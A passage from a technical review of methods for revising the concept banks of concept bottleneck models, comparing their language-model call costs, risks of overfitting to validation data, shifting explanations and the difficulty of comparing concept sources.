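They report that the model adapts to a new bank after one more pass through the training images, compared with up to 5,000 passes in the original training. They still advise caution for fine-grained or highly specialised classes.

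*Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the final layer with a language model that needs no training. The model receives the concepts' names and scores, information about the classes and a few worked examples, then chooses the class. Users can add or remove concepts in plain text. However, a linear classifier on the concept scores still shortlists the classes, so a new concept may not help if the right class is not on the shortlist.

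### What revision costs

The number of language-model calls depends mainly on whether CLIP or a language model scores the examples. The figures in the last column are calculated from each method's settings and exclude the calls that created the first bank.

| Method | Calls needed for revision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Res-CBM, HybridCBM | None | 0 |
| ESCHER | About 100 per round | 6,000 for 60 rounds |
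| CoCoBM's agent | One per concept and class, plus prompts for new concepts | 10,000 for 100 concepts and 100 classes |
| BC-LLM | One per example and update, plus one per update | About 20,000 for 1,000 patients, four concepts and five rounds |
| Evolved text features | One per example and round, plus one per round | 5,010 for 500 texts and ten rounds |
| Flexible CBM | Only the prompts for the new bank | 6,000 for ImageNet with the Label-free CBM's prompts |

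ESCHER doesn't need more language model calls when there are more images, because CLIP scores the images. BC-LLM does need more, and 20 updates on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 26 million calls. Methods that make no calls need other computation. Shang and colleagues note that converting Res-CBM's vectors one after another takes more computing time, and Liu and colleagues first had to train their GPT-2 model on 1.7 million phrases.

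Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking every concept against every class limits the size of the task. They tried checking only the pairs CLIP scored as likely, but the agent needed so many more rounds that the total work increased.

Feng and colleagues describe BC-LLM as much cheaper than scoring hundreds or thousands of fixed concepts, but the comparison depends on whether one counts questions or calls. With ten new questions per update, 20 updates require answers to 200 questions for every patient, as many as a fixed bank of 200 concepts. BC-LLM saves calls by putting ten questions into each request, but one could do the same with a fixed bank.

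### Overfitting, changing explanations and comparability

A loop that tries many concept banks on the same validation data will tend to choose one whose score is partly due to luck. Suppose 15 banks all have a true accuracy of 40%. On 400 examples, the measured accuracy of each varies with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 15 would appear to reach about 44%. Banks tested on the same examples have correlated errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

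Butler and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On GoEmotions, the first accepted revision raised cross-validation accuracy by 10 to 12 points, but the final list was only 6.3 points better on test data. They recommend stopping after five to ten rounds because later rounds rarely help. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused ESCHER's mixed results with LaBo, where each class had only 8 or 16 labelled images, and want to adapt the method to such small datasets.

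BC-LLM has the most direct protection, since it evaluates each new question on examples that did not influence the suggestion before accepting it. But it draws a new split for each update, so over time all the training data influences the bank, and a separate test set is still necessary. Jiang and colleagues' agent reduces the risk by using concept scores rather than image labels to decide what to change.

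A revision can also look successful because the test uses the same measure as the search. Tapli and colleagues mixed random words into CUB's attributes, then repeatedly removed the concept whose deletion lowered entropy most. They present the drop in entropy as evidence that the method works, but the procedure would lower entropy whether or not it removed the right words.

Each revision of a concept bank may change the model's explanations, even when its predictions stay the same. Du and colleagues show how their model explained one campus photograph with two different banks. With the original bank, the top concept was "a central quad or lawn". With the DeepSeek-V3 bank, a similar concept appeared, but the contributions were spread over more concepts. In Butler and colleagues' search on GoEmotions, only three of the ten original features remained. Anyone who has to justify an old decision,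 such as a refused loan, therefore needs the version of the bank used at the time. Jiang and colleagues' agent saves the bank after every round.

Feng and colleagues regard some of this variation as useful information. They argue that when BC-LLM's banks contain several versions of a question about smoking, the data can't distinguish between them, and that a single bank would hide this. However, their saved banks come from one continuous search. Nobody seems to have repeated a whole revision several times and measured how much the final banks overlap, as Shi and colleagues did for one-off prompts.

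Revision also makes it harder to compare concept sources, because the final bank depends on both the revision loop and the starting bank. Sehgal and colleagues ran ESCHER from a bank with a quarter of its original concepts. On the Flowers dataset, accuracy rose from 72.55% to 83.33% with the reduced bank and from 79.41% to 81.37% with the full one. A good loop may therefore make up for a poor initial bank. Testing how much the source still matters would require running the same loop, with the same number of calls, from a ConceptNet bank, a generated bank and a list of random words.
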